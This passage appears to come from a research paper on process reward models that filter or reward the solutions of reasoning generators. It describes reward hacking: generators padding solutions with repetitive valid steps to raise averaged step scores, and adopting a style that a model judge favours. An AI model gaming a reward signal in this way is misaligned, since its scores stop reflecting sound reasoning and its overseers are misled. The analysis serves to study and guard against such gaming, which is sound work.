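A PRM that overrates some kind of solution will select it repeatedly, and the generator trained on those selections will then write more of it. The same selection effect harms a large search, but here it changes the generator. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives an example of solutions that a PRM could overrate. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first among the tested models when a PRM scored its mathematical reasoning, but eighth under the paper's own measure. Its output contained repetitive passages, which the PRM scored well because each repeated step was valid on its own.

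Averaging step scores makes this problem worse, and ClawTrack, Chen and colleagues, rStar-Math and ReasonFlux-PRM all use averages. Suppose a solution has nine steps that each score 0.95 and one mistaken step that scores 0.20, for an average of 0.88. If the generator adds ten repetitive steps that each score 0.95, the average rises to 0.91, although the mistake is still there. The minimum would stay at 0.20, and the product would fall.

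Filtering a fixed set of solutions limits the damage from PRM errors because the generator can't adapt its text to the scores during training, as it can in reinforcement learning with step rewards. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a PRM trained on ground-truth labels was prone to rapid reward hacking in that setting. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a generator rewarded by GPT-4o-mini's judgements often adopted an informal, thinking-out-loud style, and other judges rated its reasoning below that of a generator rewarded by exact checks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds step scores to the reward only when the final result passes its checks. Requiring a correct answer before ranking solutions by step score gives a training set similar protection.

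Repeating selection and training makes filtering more like reinforcement learning, so the PRM may need retraining between rounds. Retraining can correct a PRM that overrates steps leading to wrong answers, because checking the final answers reveals the mistake. It helps much less with a flawed step that usually leads to the right answer, because rollout labels also rate that step as good.

The best evidence for retraining the PRM comes from rStar-Math. Guan and colleagues paired the PRM from each round with the same first-round generator, and accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% in the first round to 84.1%, 85.2% and 87.0% in the next three. The largest gain came in the second round, when they also doubled the rollouts per problem. They always scored the final step of a training solution against the true answer rather than with the PRM. This check may have done as much as retraining to keep errors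 out of the training data.

In ReST-MCTS, retraining the PRM improved its guidance of search on MATH, but the generators did not keep improving. Mistral's accuracy on MATH rose to 31.1% after the first round and fell to 24.4% after the second. The PRM's errors may not explain this fall, since ReST-EM, which uses no PRM, caused a similar one in its first round. The main comparisons in both papers lack a run with a frozen PRM and measure only final answers, so they can't show whether flawed reasoning was becoming more common among solutions with correct answers.
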